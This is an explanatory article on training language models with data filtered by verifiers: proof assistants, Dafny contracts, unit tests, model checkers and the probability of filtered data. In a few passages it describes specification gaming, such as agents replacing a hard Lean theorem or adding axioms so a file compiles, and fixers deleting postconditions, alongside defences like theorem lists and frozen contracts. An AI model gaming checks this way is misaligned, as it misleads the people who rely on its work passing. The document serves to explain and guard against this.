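# Formal specifications as ground truth for training data: what verifier-filtered datasets teach and what they miss

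## What does it mean to use a specification as ground truth?

A verifier-filtered dataset is a collection of training examples that an automatic checker has accepted. A language model writes many candidate outputs, such as solutions to mathematics problems or short computer programs. The checker tests each candidate against a specification, which is a precise statement of what the output must satisfy, and developers train a model on the candidates that pass. The checker's verdict replaces a human label, so the developers are treating the specification as ground truth, the standard that separates good examples from bad ones.

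The main reason to use a specification as ground truth is the cost of human labels. Language models tend to answer hard questions more accurately when they write out intermediate reasoning first, so developers want worked reasoning to train on. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, noted that paying people to write it is expensive, and that nobody can do it for every interesting problem. They instead started with 9,741 multiple-choice questions with known answers, and ten worked examples. They showed a model the examples, let it write reasoning for all the questions, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe a similar procedure as adding data "without any human effort". That is true of the reasoning, but people still had to supply the questions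 and the answer key.

### The basic terms

A *specification* is a precise statement of the conditions an output must satisfy. It can be a logical formula, an answer key, a test suite, or a set of preconditions and postconditions (what holds before a program runs and what must hold afterwards). A *verifier*, or checker, is the program or model that decides whether an output satisfies the specification. The *intended behaviour* is what the people who wrote the specification wanted, whether or not they stated it.

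Verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. In a *false acceptance*, the verifier accepts an output that lacks the property it is supposed to test, and in a *false rejection*, it rejects an output that has the property. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives a simple example of false rejection in which a checker that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, even though they are equal.

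"Passed" is a *proxy label* that developers use in place of "good", the judgement they care about. Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume that reasoning which leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning which does not. This is plausible, but their multiple-choice questions had five options each, so a random guess with nonsensical reasoning would pass one time in five.

Gupta and Joshi point out that whether a lucky guess counts as a false acceptance depends on what the designer wanted the verifier to measure. The verifier is right to accept the guess if the target is a correct final answer, but wrong if the target is valid reasoning. It helps to use the term only when the verifier misjudges the property it was built to test. If that property was the wrong one, the specification is at fault, and debugging the verifier won't fix it.

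### A sorting function

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes the specification "the output is in order", meaning that an output $y_1, \dots, y_n$ must satisfy $y_i \le y_{i+1}$ for every $i$ from 1 to $n-1$. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification on every input, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers that could be in the wrong order. A verifier is therefore correct to accept this program, even though the program doesn't sort.

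A *weak specification* accepts unwanted outputs as well as intended ones. In the extreme case, a *vacuous* specification accepts almost any output. An output that satisfies the stated specification but fails the intended behaviour is an instance of *specification gaming*, whether or not it was planned.

The repair is to also require that the output contain exactly the input's elements, each as many times as it occurs in the input. If the output only had to have the same length as the input, a list of zeros would pass. If it only had to contain the same numbers, without counting them, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would pass. Only one list of numbers is in order and meets the full requirement, so the specification now determines the result completely. It is a *faithful specification*, which means it matches the intended meaning of the informal task.

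The specification still doesn't cover speed, readability or safety, so the verifier gives the same verdict to a good sorting program and to many bad ones. A program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds a sorted one satisfies the specification, even though twenty different numbers have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ arrangements. A program with meaningless variable names that no colleague could maintain also satisfies it, as does one that sorts the list correctly and then deletes a file.

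People could state some of this if they tried. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes performance harnesses, which pair a correctness test with a timed workload so that a machine can measure speed. Readability is harder to specify. For safety, the writer would need to list nearly everything the program must not do.

### Three separate questions

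An accepted example therefore leaves three things to ask about:

1. Verdict: did the verifier apply the specification correctly?
2. Faithfulness: does the specification match what its writers meant?
3. Coverage: does it include everything that matters?

A bug in the order check would be a problem of verdict, the empty list is a problem of faithfulness, and the file-deleting program is a problem of coverage. These problems need different remedies. Gupta and Joshi point out that when training uses language-model judges to score outputs against written criteria, a better judge corrects wrong verdicts but does not fix badly chosen criteria. Similarly, a perfect verifier in the sorting case would still accept the empty list.

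The line between faithfulness and coverage is less clear. Someone who asks for a sorted list presumably also wants it within a reasonable time, so a specification that omits running time could also be called unfaithful. A workable rule is to call it a faithfulness problem when the writers tried to state a requirement and got it wrong, and a coverage problem when they never tried to state it.

An old example shows how easily a gap survives a flawless proof. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, published in 1969, introduced the notation $P\{Q\}R$. It means that if the assertion $P$ is true before program $Q$ starts, then $R$ will be true when $Q$ finishes. He used it to prove a property of a small program that divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction. When the program stops, the quotient $q$ and remainder $r$ satisfy

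$$x = r + y \times q \quad\text{and}\quad r < y.$$

Hoare called this a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. For example, when $y = 0$, the program subtracts zero forever, yet the theorem stays true because it only concerns runs that finish. Hoare stated that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates. Read in the same way, even the repaired sorting specification admits a program that loops forever.

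Larger software is harder to specify completely. Cade Metz reports in The New York Times on companies that want AI systems to prove software free of bugs. He notes that someone must first write a formal specification of how an application should behave. Even then, the application may behave in ways that let attackers in, because its designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

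### What an acceptance guarantees

Verifiers differ in how strongly their acceptance of an output shows that it meets its specification. The ranking below runs from strongest to weakest and is based only on this difference.

Proof assistants, such as Lean or Rocq, give the strongest guarantee. They are programs in which a small core, called the kernel, checks every step of a formal proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms of the logic and any extra assumptions the proof declares. A proof about all lists therefore covers every list. However, Gupta and Joshi note that the Lean kernel does not certify that the statement encodes the intended problem. Model checkers offer a comparable guarantee for systems that move between states, such as a railway signalling scheme. They explore the states that a model of the system can reach and test a formula such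 as "two trains never occupy the same section of track". An exhaustive search is as good as a proof for that model, but some tools search only up to a fixed number of steps, and their guarantee ends there. Neither kind of search checks whether the model resembles the actual railway.

Verification-aware languages, such as Dafny and Verus, let programmers write pre- and postconditions next to the code, and a tool then tries to prove that the code meets them. Acceptance means that the code satisfies its written contract on every permitted input. This guarantee ranks slightly lower because the user has to trust more software, usually a translator and an automated solver, both much larger than a proof kernel. These languages also let programmers mark facts for the tool to assume without proof, so acceptance is reliable only if those assumptions are true.

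Symbolic answer comparison is common in mathematics. The checker extracts the final answer from a solution and tests by algebra whether it equals the answer key, so $x(x+1)$ and $x^2+x$ count as the same. If the software parses both correctly, acceptance guarantees that the two answers match, but the reasoning or the key may still be wrong.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An acceptance means that the program behaved correctly on those inputs in that run. An answer check covers its whole specification with one comparison, but a test suite only samples the behaviour of a program that may face infinitely many inputs. Hoare complained in 1969 that programmers try a reasonable variety of cases and then believe the program will always work. Jain describes ways to draw a better sample, though it is still a sample. Input generators produce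 random and awkward cases, and equivalence harnesses run the new code alongside a trusted reference. Much the same limit applies to what Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, call environmental verification, where a checker inspects the files, web pages or other state that a software agent leaves behind. An acceptance there means that one run ended in an acceptable state.

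Language models used as judges rank at the bottom. A model reads the output, perhaps alongside a reference answer or a list of criteria, and gives a verdict. Acceptance means only that the model approved, which is evidence of quality, sometimes good evidence, but not a guarantee. Gupta and Joshi cite cases in which researchers got judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon. Developers still use these judges because there may be nothing better for open-ended writing or medical advice.

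This is not a ranking of how good the resulting training data are. In the sorting example, a machine-checked proof that "the output is in order" covers every possible list, but it also certifies a program that always returns an empty list. A single unit test, that 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3, rejects that program. Jain observes that formal contracts are also expensive to write and require specialist skill. This probably partly explains why so much training relies on tests and answer keys instead.

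### From verdict to training

*Fine-tuning* takes a model that has already had general training and trains it further on a smaller, selected set of examples, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar outputs. The simplest way to obtain such a set with a verifier is *rejection sampling*, which means drawing many outputs from a model and keeping only the ones the verifier accepts. The share it accepts is the *pass rate*, so a hundred attempts at a problem with a pass rate of 4% yield four training examples. *Expert iteration* repeats the cycle of sampling, filtering and training, each time with the newly trained model, in the hope that it will solve problems the previous one could not.

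In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, no stored dataset of accepted outputs stands between the verifier and the model. The model produces outputs, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model in response before it produces more. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models, sets the reward $v(x,y)$ for answering prompt $x$ with output $y$ at 10 if the output is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises the average of

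$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right].$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, drifts from its starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

A filter and a reward can use the very same verdict and still teach differently. Zelikman and colleagues show that their filter approximates a reinforcement-learning update in which each attempt contributes

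$$\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}=y)\,\nabla \log p_M(\hat{y},\hat{r}\mid x).$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the model's reasoning, $\hat{y}$ its answer and $y$ the correct answer. The first factor is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The rest is the direction to adjust the model to make that attempt more probable. Failed attempts are multiplied by zero, so the model learns only from successful ones.

Many RLVR systems train on rejected attempts as well as accepted ones. In a widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the verifier accepts two attempts out of eight, and accepted attempts get a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so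 each accepted attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Training pushes the model towards the accepted attempts and away from the rejected ones. If all eight attempts receive the same verdict, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, whereas a filter would keep all eight if they were accepted.

A verifier's mistakes have different effects when it filters a dataset than when it supplies a reward. If a filter wrongly rejects a correct output, the dataset loses an example, but if GRPO receives the same rejection alongside some acceptances, it trains the model away from something correct. Wrongly accepted outputs do harm in both settings, but people can inspect and clean a stored dataset before training. A reward acts on new outputs from a model that keeps changing, and those outputs can drift towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.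 Expert iteration falls between the two, because each round of filtering also shapes the model that produces the next round's candidates.

### A short history

The idea of checking a program against a written statement is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Leroy's lecture *How can we reason about software?* (2021) traces it to three papers. In 1949 Alan Turing proposed that programmers write down assertions about the states a machine can reach, so that a checker could verify them one by one, and he tried this on a routine that computed factorials using only addition. He also asked for a proof that the routine would stop, based on a quantity that keeps decreasing until it reaches zero. Robert Floyd attached assertions to flowcharts in 1967, and Hoare turned the approach into axioms and rules for program text in 1969. Hoare expected program proving to pay for itself eventually, given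 the rising cost of programming errors, but only if someone could describe the user's intentions rigorously. Proof assistants later took over the tedious checking. One of them, Lean, began more than a decade ago, according to Metz, as a tool that the Microsoft researcher Leonardo de Moura built for human programmers.

The use of verdicts to train models is much more recent. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration for games, in which a slow search procedure, the expert, finds strong moves, and a fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate them and then guides the next search. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) still uses the term in that sense. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to written reasoning, replacing the expert with a fixed check of the final answer. In 2023, Yuan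 and colleagues studied a simpler version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples up to a hundred solutions per question from a model and trains on the distinct correct ones. The term RLVR dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents the method as a simplified form of earlier work, including STaR. Gupta and Joshi credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the method and report that the method now underpins most open reasoning models.

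## How is a verifier-filtered dataset built?

Most of the work in building a verifier-filtered dataset is getting the specification and the outputs into a form a machine can read. After that, sampling outputs and checking them is easy. This preparation is trivial for multiple-choice questions, because the answer key is the specification and every output ends in a letter. Driving instructions, proofs, programs and software repairs need extra steps before a verifier can check them, and a mistake in any of those steps can change the result.

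### Driving instructions and traffic rules

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) wanted a language model to write safe driving instructions without paying people to rate them. They asked Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to list the steps in tasks such as turning right at a traffic light.

A model checker can't process English, so each answer was converted into a *finite-state controller*, a simple machine whose next action depends on its current state and inputs. The language model first rephrased its own steps using a fixed list of conditions, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. A parser then reduced the sentences to verb phrases and keywords such as "if", and an algorithm built a controller with one state per step.

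The specification was a set of 15 traffic rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events unfold over time. Task designers can write such rules themselves or take them from an existing rule book. One of the 15 is

$$\Box\big((\text{car from left} \lor \text{pedestrian at right}) \rightarrow \lnot\,\text{turn right}\big).$$

The box means "at every moment", $\lor$ means "or", the arrow means "if … then" and $\lnot$ means "not". In words, whenever a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right, the vehicle does not turn right.

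The choice of a single symbol can change what a rule allows. Another rule is $\Box(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{stop})$, where the diamond means "eventually". It requires the vehicle to stop at some point after a pedestrian appears but sets no deadline, so a vehicle that passed the pedestrian and stopped at the next junction would satisfy it. A separate rule covers the most dangerous case by forbidding the vehicle from driving straight on with a pedestrian in front.

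The model checker also needs a description of the world in which the controller operates. Yang and colleagues supplied one for each type of junction, as a list of possible states and the permitted changes between them. Three lamps on a traffic light could in principle be on or off in eight combinations, but their example keeps only three states, red, green and yellow, which follow each other in a fixed order. The model checker, NuSMV, then combined the world model $\mathcal{M}$ with the controller $\mathcal{C}$ and tested, for each rule $\Phi$, whether

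$$\mathcal{M} \otimes \mathcal{C} \models \Phi,$$

which means that every possible run of the combined system satisfies the rule. If a rule fails, NuSMV returns a counterexample, a sequence of states that breaks it.

The counterexamples can be subtle. Before fine-tuning, Llama2 gave sensible-looking steps for the right turn: move forward on green, check for cars on the left, check for pedestrians on the right, then turn. NuSMV found a run in which the light goes back to red and a car arrives from the left just after the pedestrian check. The controller doesn't check again, so it turns into the car's path. Yang and colleagues argue that a human inspector would rarely catch this. They are probably right, which is a good reason to prefer a model checker to human raters for this task.

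Verdicts became training data through comparison. For any two answers to the same task, Yang and colleagues preferred the one whose controller satisfied more rules, so ten answers could give up to 45 pairs. They collected about 3,000 pairs and trained on them with direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, this method pushes up the quantity

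$$\big[\log p_\theta(y_w|x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)\big] - \big[\log p_\theta(y_l|x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)\big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. In other words, the model learns to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one by a wider margin than it did at the start.

The rejected answer therefore stays in the dataset as an example for the model to move away from, but the pair doesn't record the counterexample or which rules failed. Every rule also counts the same, so an answer that breaks only one rule, about pedestrians, ranks above one that breaks two rules about moving off when the way is clear.

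After training, the share of the 15 rules that the controllers satisfied rose from 60% to 90%. It also rose on tasks outside the training set. In the driving simulator Carla, five of the rules held in a larger share of runs than before. These results are decent evidence that the model learned the rules, but weak evidence of better driving in any other respect, because the score came from the same kind of rule-checking that was used to pick the training answers.

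Some of the gain could also come from the translation of text into a controller. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rephrasing step can introduce mistakes that break rules, and they want training to teach the model wording that translates cleanly. A model could therefore score higher because its instructions became safer or because they became easier to parse, and the 60% and 90% figures don't separate the two.

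The world model matters just as much. Yang and colleagues prove that a rule that holds in the model also holds in the real system, but this guarantee applies only if the model captures every change the real system allows. The verification also assumes that every action succeeds, for example, that brakes always work.

The left-turn example shows what verification can miss. Before training, Llama2's answer was to wait for a green arrow, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. It failed one rule, probably because the final instruction to turn repeats none of the earlier checks. After training, the answer was to stop if the arrow is not green and turn left if it is. This passes all 15 rules, but it no longer mentions oncoming traffic, since no rule requires a driver with a green arrow to wait for it. It also doesn't check for cars from the left, yet it passes a rule against turning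 left while one is there, presumably because the world model never has such a car while the arrow is green. At a real junction, a car sometimes does come from the left during a green arrow because its driver has run a red light.

### Proofs

Checking a candidate proof against a formal statement in a proof assistant is a solved problem, and it requires no model of physical things such as roads or brakes. But formal statements are scarce, because mathematicians have written far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean. Developers create more through *autoformalization*, in which a language model translates informal problems into formal ones.

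*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) prints a typical prompt for this job. The model must translate a statement faithfully, must not attempt a proof, and must end the file with the placeholder `sorry`. Given the claim that $n^2+n$ is even for every integer $n$, a good translation would be:

```lean
theorem even_example (n : ℤ) : Even (n^2 + n) := by sorry
```

The placeholder stands in for the missing proof, so Lean can check whether the statement is well formed before anyone has proved it. This is a much weaker test than checking the meaning. If the translator wrote `n^2 + 1` by mistake, Lean would still accept the statement as well formed, even though it is false when $n = 2$.

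*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use such mistakes. The paper's system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained on about 80 million Lean statements that a language model had produced from about 1 million informal problems. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. The mistaken statement above is a bad translation but still a valid exercise, because the counterexample $n = 2$ disproves it. Hubert and colleagues therefore consider every statement useful for training, even if it doesn't match the original problem.

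AlphaProof learned in stages:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text.
2. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib, a large library of proofs that people wrote in Lean. Each step pairs the current state of a proof with the *tactic*, a small program that advances the proof, which a person used there.
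3. In the main stage, the network suggested tactics and a search procedure explored combinations of them. Lean executed each tactic and checked the finished proofs, and the network trained on the successful proofs and disproofs, which made the next round of search stronger.

This is close to the expert iteration that researchers first used for games, although Hubert and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning.

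A proof counts only if Lean accepts it, but the designers also made shorter proofs score higher by subtracting one point for each tactic. When a proof splits into separate goals, only the longest branch affects the score. If one goal takes three tactics and the other takes nine, the proof loses nine points for them rather than twelve. This encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

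Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so a bad translation does little harm in training, but in a competition a proof of the wrong statement earns no points. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts therefore translated the five non-geometry problems, and AlphaProof proved three of them. When people rely on a result whose translation nobody has checked, the question is whether the specification is faithful to the original problem.

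Many open provers use a simpler version of the loop with a stored dataset. According to *FORMAL DISCO* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026), two of them, DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover, repeatedly translate problems, search for proofs, discard the proofs Lean rejects, and retrain on the rest.

In July, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) announced a more recent open model that learned to work on whole projects as well as single theorems. Mistral AI trained it first with *mid-training*, which continues a model's general training on more specialised material, then with supervised fine-tuning, and finally with reinforcement learning using an algorithm called CISPO. Mistral AI has disclosed more about the reinforcement learning than about the other two stages, and its announcement doesn't explain how the company selected the fine-tuning examples.

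The reinforcement learning used two environments. In the simpler one, the model must prove or disprove a given theorem. It submits an attempt, reads the error messages from Lean's compiler, and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In the other, the model edits files, runs commands and completes partial proofs across a project. At the end, Mistral AI's version of a tool called SafeVerify checks the work against a list of target theorems.

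The list is necessary because an agent that can edit files can also edit the theorem. It might replace a difficult statement with an easy one, or add the conclusion as an axiom, and the file would still compile. Mistral AI described Lean as "a perfect verifier" when it introduced the first Leanstral, which is reasonable if the question is only whether a proof establishes its statement. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) notes that a successful Lean check does not show whether the agent preserved the intended statement, whether it avoided reference solutions, or whether reviewers later saw the same file that Lean checked. The paper's remedy is to isolate the workspace and audit the axioms behind each proof.

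### Verified programs

A verified program needs a specification, an implementation and usually some hints for the prover, and people have written very few complete examples. Poesia and colleagues note that DafnyBench, the largest earlier public collection of Dafny programs, contains fewer than 800 files. Language models can write more examples, but a model that writes both the specification and the code can make verification easy by writing a specification that requires very little of the code.

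Models also struggle to infer what existing code should do. In a Mistral AI test, software translated Rust code from 57 projects into Lean, and Leanstral 1.5 guessed the programmer's intent and wrote properties the code should have. The process flagged 47 violated properties, but only 11 pointed to real bugs. In many of the other 36 cases, presumably the code was fine and the guessed property was wrong.

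*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this guesswork by starting from about 12,800 programming-contest problems that already have a description, a working Python solution and tests. Before any attempt at an implementation, a language model wrote a Dafny contract for each problem, consisting of a method signature, preconditions, postconditions and test cases.

They then tested the contract itself. Their method is easiest to see with the contract for a program that returns the larger of two numbers:

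```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
```

Suppose a test has inputs 2 and 3 and expected output 3. A *soundness* check determines whether the contract permits the expected output. If it doesn't, the contract contradicts a known correct example. A *completeness* check determines whether the contract also permits a wrong output, such as 7. The first `ensures` line alone permits 7, because 7 is at least as large as both inputs, but the second line rules it out.

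Ideally, Dafny would prove that no answer except 3 satisfies the contract, but such proofs are often too hard for its automated solver, so a language model supplies specific wrong answers to test instead. Both checks cover only the tested inputs, and the contract could still be too weak for others. The results also go to a language-model judge, which gives feedback for the next attempt, so what the pipeline eventually proves by machine depends partly on a language model's judgment.

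The checks are there because Bakšys and colleagues found that generated postconditions were often too weak, and that repeated error correction made them weaker. This makes sense, since deleting a demanding postcondition is an easy way to remove an error. In one of their examples without the checks, a program that tests for arithmetic progressions had no postconditions, so any method that ran safely and finished would have met its contract.

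Once the contract is ready, a model writes the code and the hints for the prover. The model may rewrite the surrounding specifications and add postconditions, which only makes the task harder, but it must keep every original postcondition and leave the preconditions unchanged. A new precondition could make the task meaningless. For example, a method with the precondition `false` has no permitted inputs, so any code satisfies its contract. Dafny must then prove the program correct, and the compiled program must pass all the tests.

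This produced 2,751 verified programs, roughly one for every five problems. The success rate fell from 47% on the easiest problems to about 20% on the hardest. These rates indicate only the trend, because the breakdown by difficulty adds up to 4,417 successes rather than 2,751, and Bakšys and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The rest of the material did not all go to waste. Bakšys and colleagues broke the pipeline's records into 19,385 training examples:

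| Training task | Examples |
|---|---:|
| Write a program from a description | 2,751 |
| Write a specification from a description | 5,225 |
| Write a program from a specification | 2,751 |
| Repair a specification | 2,353 |
| Repair an implementation | 4,562 |
| Restore missing proof hints | 1,743 |

The two repair tasks make up more than a third of the dataset. Their questions include failed attempts that an ordinary filter would discard, and their answers are the corrections, so the model sees mistakes without learning to produce them. For the last task, Bakšys and colleagues stripped the hints from finished programs and trained the model to put them back. They left out about 1,000 programs that verified without any hints.

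Poesia and colleagues take a much more open-ended approach in Formal Disco. Nobody supplies a problem, a reference solution or a test. Three kinds of language-model worker build programs in Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a tool for verifying C code:

- An *initiator* reads a randomly chosen project description from GitHub, sometimes with extracts from the language's manual, and writes a small program with its own specification and proof.
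- A *fixer* receives a program that failed, along with the error messages, and proposes a change. After three unsuccessful attempts the system drops the task.
- An *extender* takes a working program and adds something to it, such as a new method or theorem.

A worker succeeds if the resulting program compiles and verifies. Passing shows that the program agrees with its own specification, but there is no outside standard for what the program should do. This test would not stop a fixer from deleting the postcondition that caused the failure. ATLAS tries to prevent this kind of weakening by freezing contracts.

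Poesia and colleagues do recognise a related danger, which is that workers could succeed by writing only simple programs. Their answer is to train on unusual ones. For a feature $f$ of a program $p$, such as the structure of its loops, they compute the *surprisal*

$$S(f,p,\mathcal{D}) = -\log P_f^{\mathcal{D}}(f(p)),$$

where $P_f^{\mathcal{D}}(f(p))$ is the share of programs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with the same value of that feature. If 90% of programs have no loops, a program without loops has a surprisal of about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). A loop structure found in 1% of programs has a surprisal of about 4.6.

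Each program is ranked on four features: the number of annotations per method, the size of its *lemmas* (auxiliary theorems), its loop structure and the size of its methods. Its best rank among the four determines its overall place, so a program only has to be unusual in one way to rank highly. The next round of training uses the top third of successful examples and leaves out the rest, even though the verifier accepted them too.

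The first round of data came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, two proprietary models from Anthropic. Claude wrote a valid new program in about 23% of attempts in Dafny and 11% in Verus. Poesia and colleagues used these programs to train Qwen 2.5-Coder 32B, a cheaper open model. Over several rounds, they used Qwen to generate more data and trained it on the combined results. The resulting datasets contain more than 100,000 verified programs.

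Much of the variety came from the GitHub descriptions. When Poesia and colleagues removed them in a test with Claude Opus, the programs drifted towards textbook material such as stacks and list reversal, and the share of attempts that produced a verified program fell from 23.0% to 12.8%. Building programs in small steps made them longer. A single agent that had to write each program in one go averaged 85 lines per program, while the three workers together averaged 268.

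Favouring rare examples is a sensible way to avoid thousands of near-copies, but it doesn't replace checking specifications. A long program with an elaborate loop can still have a specification that barely constrains its result. ATLAS guards against this better by checking specifications for soundness and completeness, though it needs problems that people have already solved and tested. These checks also seem to help training, since without them the fine-tuned model's success rate on one program-writing benchmark was 58.4% instead of 65.8%.

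### Software repair

Most working software has no formal contract, so pipelines for software repair rely on tests. A repair task consists of a project with a fault, a description of the fault, and tests that fail because of it. A coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, works on the project over many turns. The full record of its actions and the computer's responses is a *trajectory*. If the tests that failed at the start pass at the end, and the other tests still pass, developers keep the trajectory as a training example.

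In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built more than 8,000 such tasks from *commits*, the saved changes in a project's history. A commit that fixes a fault provides the code before and after the repair. Tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one become the specification. If a project lacks suitable tests, a language model can write them. A model also writes the description of the fault by working backwards from the change. A stronger model then attempts the tasks, and its successful trajectories become training data for a smaller one.

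The programmer who made the original repair influences the specification without writing it. This is convenient because the repair at least satisfied someone who knew the project, but it can also add accidental details to the specification. If the programmer chose a particular error message, a test may require that exact message, and an agent that repairs the fault but words the message differently will fail.

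In software repair, the tests are run on the finished project, and their single result applies to everything the agent did along the way. An agent may diagnose the fault correctly and still have its whole trajectory discarded because of a typing error in its last edit. Another may misread the fault, change the wrong file, revert the change and eventually find the answer, and all of those steps enter the training set. AlphaProof gets much finer feedback because Lean executes every tactic and rejects invalid ones immediately.

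## What does keeping only accepted examples do to the data?

The pipelines for driving rules, proofs, programs and repairs differ in most ways, but in the last step of each, developers use a verifier's verdicts to choose what a model trains on. Keeping only the accepted outputs changes which problems and outputs are in the training data, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Most of these changes follow from elementary probability, so developers can estimate them before training.

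### The filtered distribution

For a given prompt, a language model assigns each possible output $y$ a probability $p(y)$. Let $v(y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. Keeping only accepted outputs replaces $p(y)$ with

$$p(y \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(y)\,v(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,v(y).$$

Filtering sets the probability of every rejected output to zero and multiplies the probability of every accepted output by $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the pass rate. Suppose a model writes a neat correct solution 6% of the time, a clumsy correct one 4%, and a wrong one otherwise. After filtering, the neat solution has probability 60% and the clumsy one 40%. The ratio is still three to two, so the filter has not favored the neat solution over the clumsy one.

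The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Here that ratio is $1/Z$ for every output that survives, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{accepted})\,\|\,p\big) = \log\frac{1}{Z} = -\log Z.$$

The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is 2.3 nats (natural-log units) at a pass rate of 10% and 0.7 nats at 50%. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) points out that no other distribution that always passes the verifier is closer to the original by this measure.

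The KL divergence between the filtered and original outputs depends only on the pass rate, so it is a poor measure of how much behaviour changes. A model that solves every problem but leaves the answer out of the required box nine times out of ten has the same pass rate as one that gets the mathematics wrong nine times out of ten. Filtering shifts both by 2.3 nats, though the first model needs a formatting habit and the second needs to get better at mathematics. An important change can also produce a tiny divergence. If one output in a hundred deletes a file and the verifier rejects it, filtering removes that behaviour from the data completely, but the divergence is only 0.01 nats.

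The figure also describes the filtered data, and a trained model may stop well short of it. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give a lower bound on the divergence for a model that raises its success rate on a problem from $a$ to $\eta$:

$$\eta \log\frac{\eta}{a} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-a}.$$

Going from 10% to 50% requires at least 0.5 nats. Going all the way to 100% requires the full 2.3.

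All of this assumes that the model trains on its own outputs. When Claude writes the programs and Qwen trains on them, as in Formal Disco, the accepted programs may be very different from anything Qwen would write, whatever the pass rate. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on science questions. Models that learned from their own correct answers diverged much less from the starting model than models that reached the same score by learning from outside answers.

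This matters because divergence seems to predict forgetting. In an experiment with a toy network and images of handwritten digits, divergence on the new task, measured in the direction used above, explained 93% of the variation in how much the network forgot of an earlier task. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained at most 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues say nobody has yet explained the mechanism.

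### Hard problems yield the dirtiest data

Now suppose the verifier sometimes accepts wrong outputs. Let $a$ be the model's true success rate on a problem and $e$ the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and assume that it never rejects a correct one. By Bayes' rule, as Rao and colleagues show, the wrong share of the accepted data is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,e}{a + (1-a)\,e}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output and a fraction $e = 2\%$ of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts at a problem the model solves half the time, the verifier accepts 500 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, so about 2% of the accepted data is wrong. If the model solves the problem only 5% of the time, the verifier accepts 50 correct outputs and 19 wrong ones, so about 28% is wrong.

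| Success rate | Pass rate | Wrong share of accepted data |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 51.0% | 2% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 7% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |

The same verifier with the same error rate produces nearly clean data on one problem and mostly wrong data on another. The formula treats $e$ as constant, which Rao and colleagues admit is a simplification, because a random guess passes more easily on a multiple-choice question than on an open one.

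People sometimes draw more samples in the hope of getting better examples. For any single problem this leaves the expected wrong share exactly where it was. What changes is which problems get into the dataset, because a problem with pass rate $\rho$ yields at least one accepted output in $N$ attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-\rho)^N.$$

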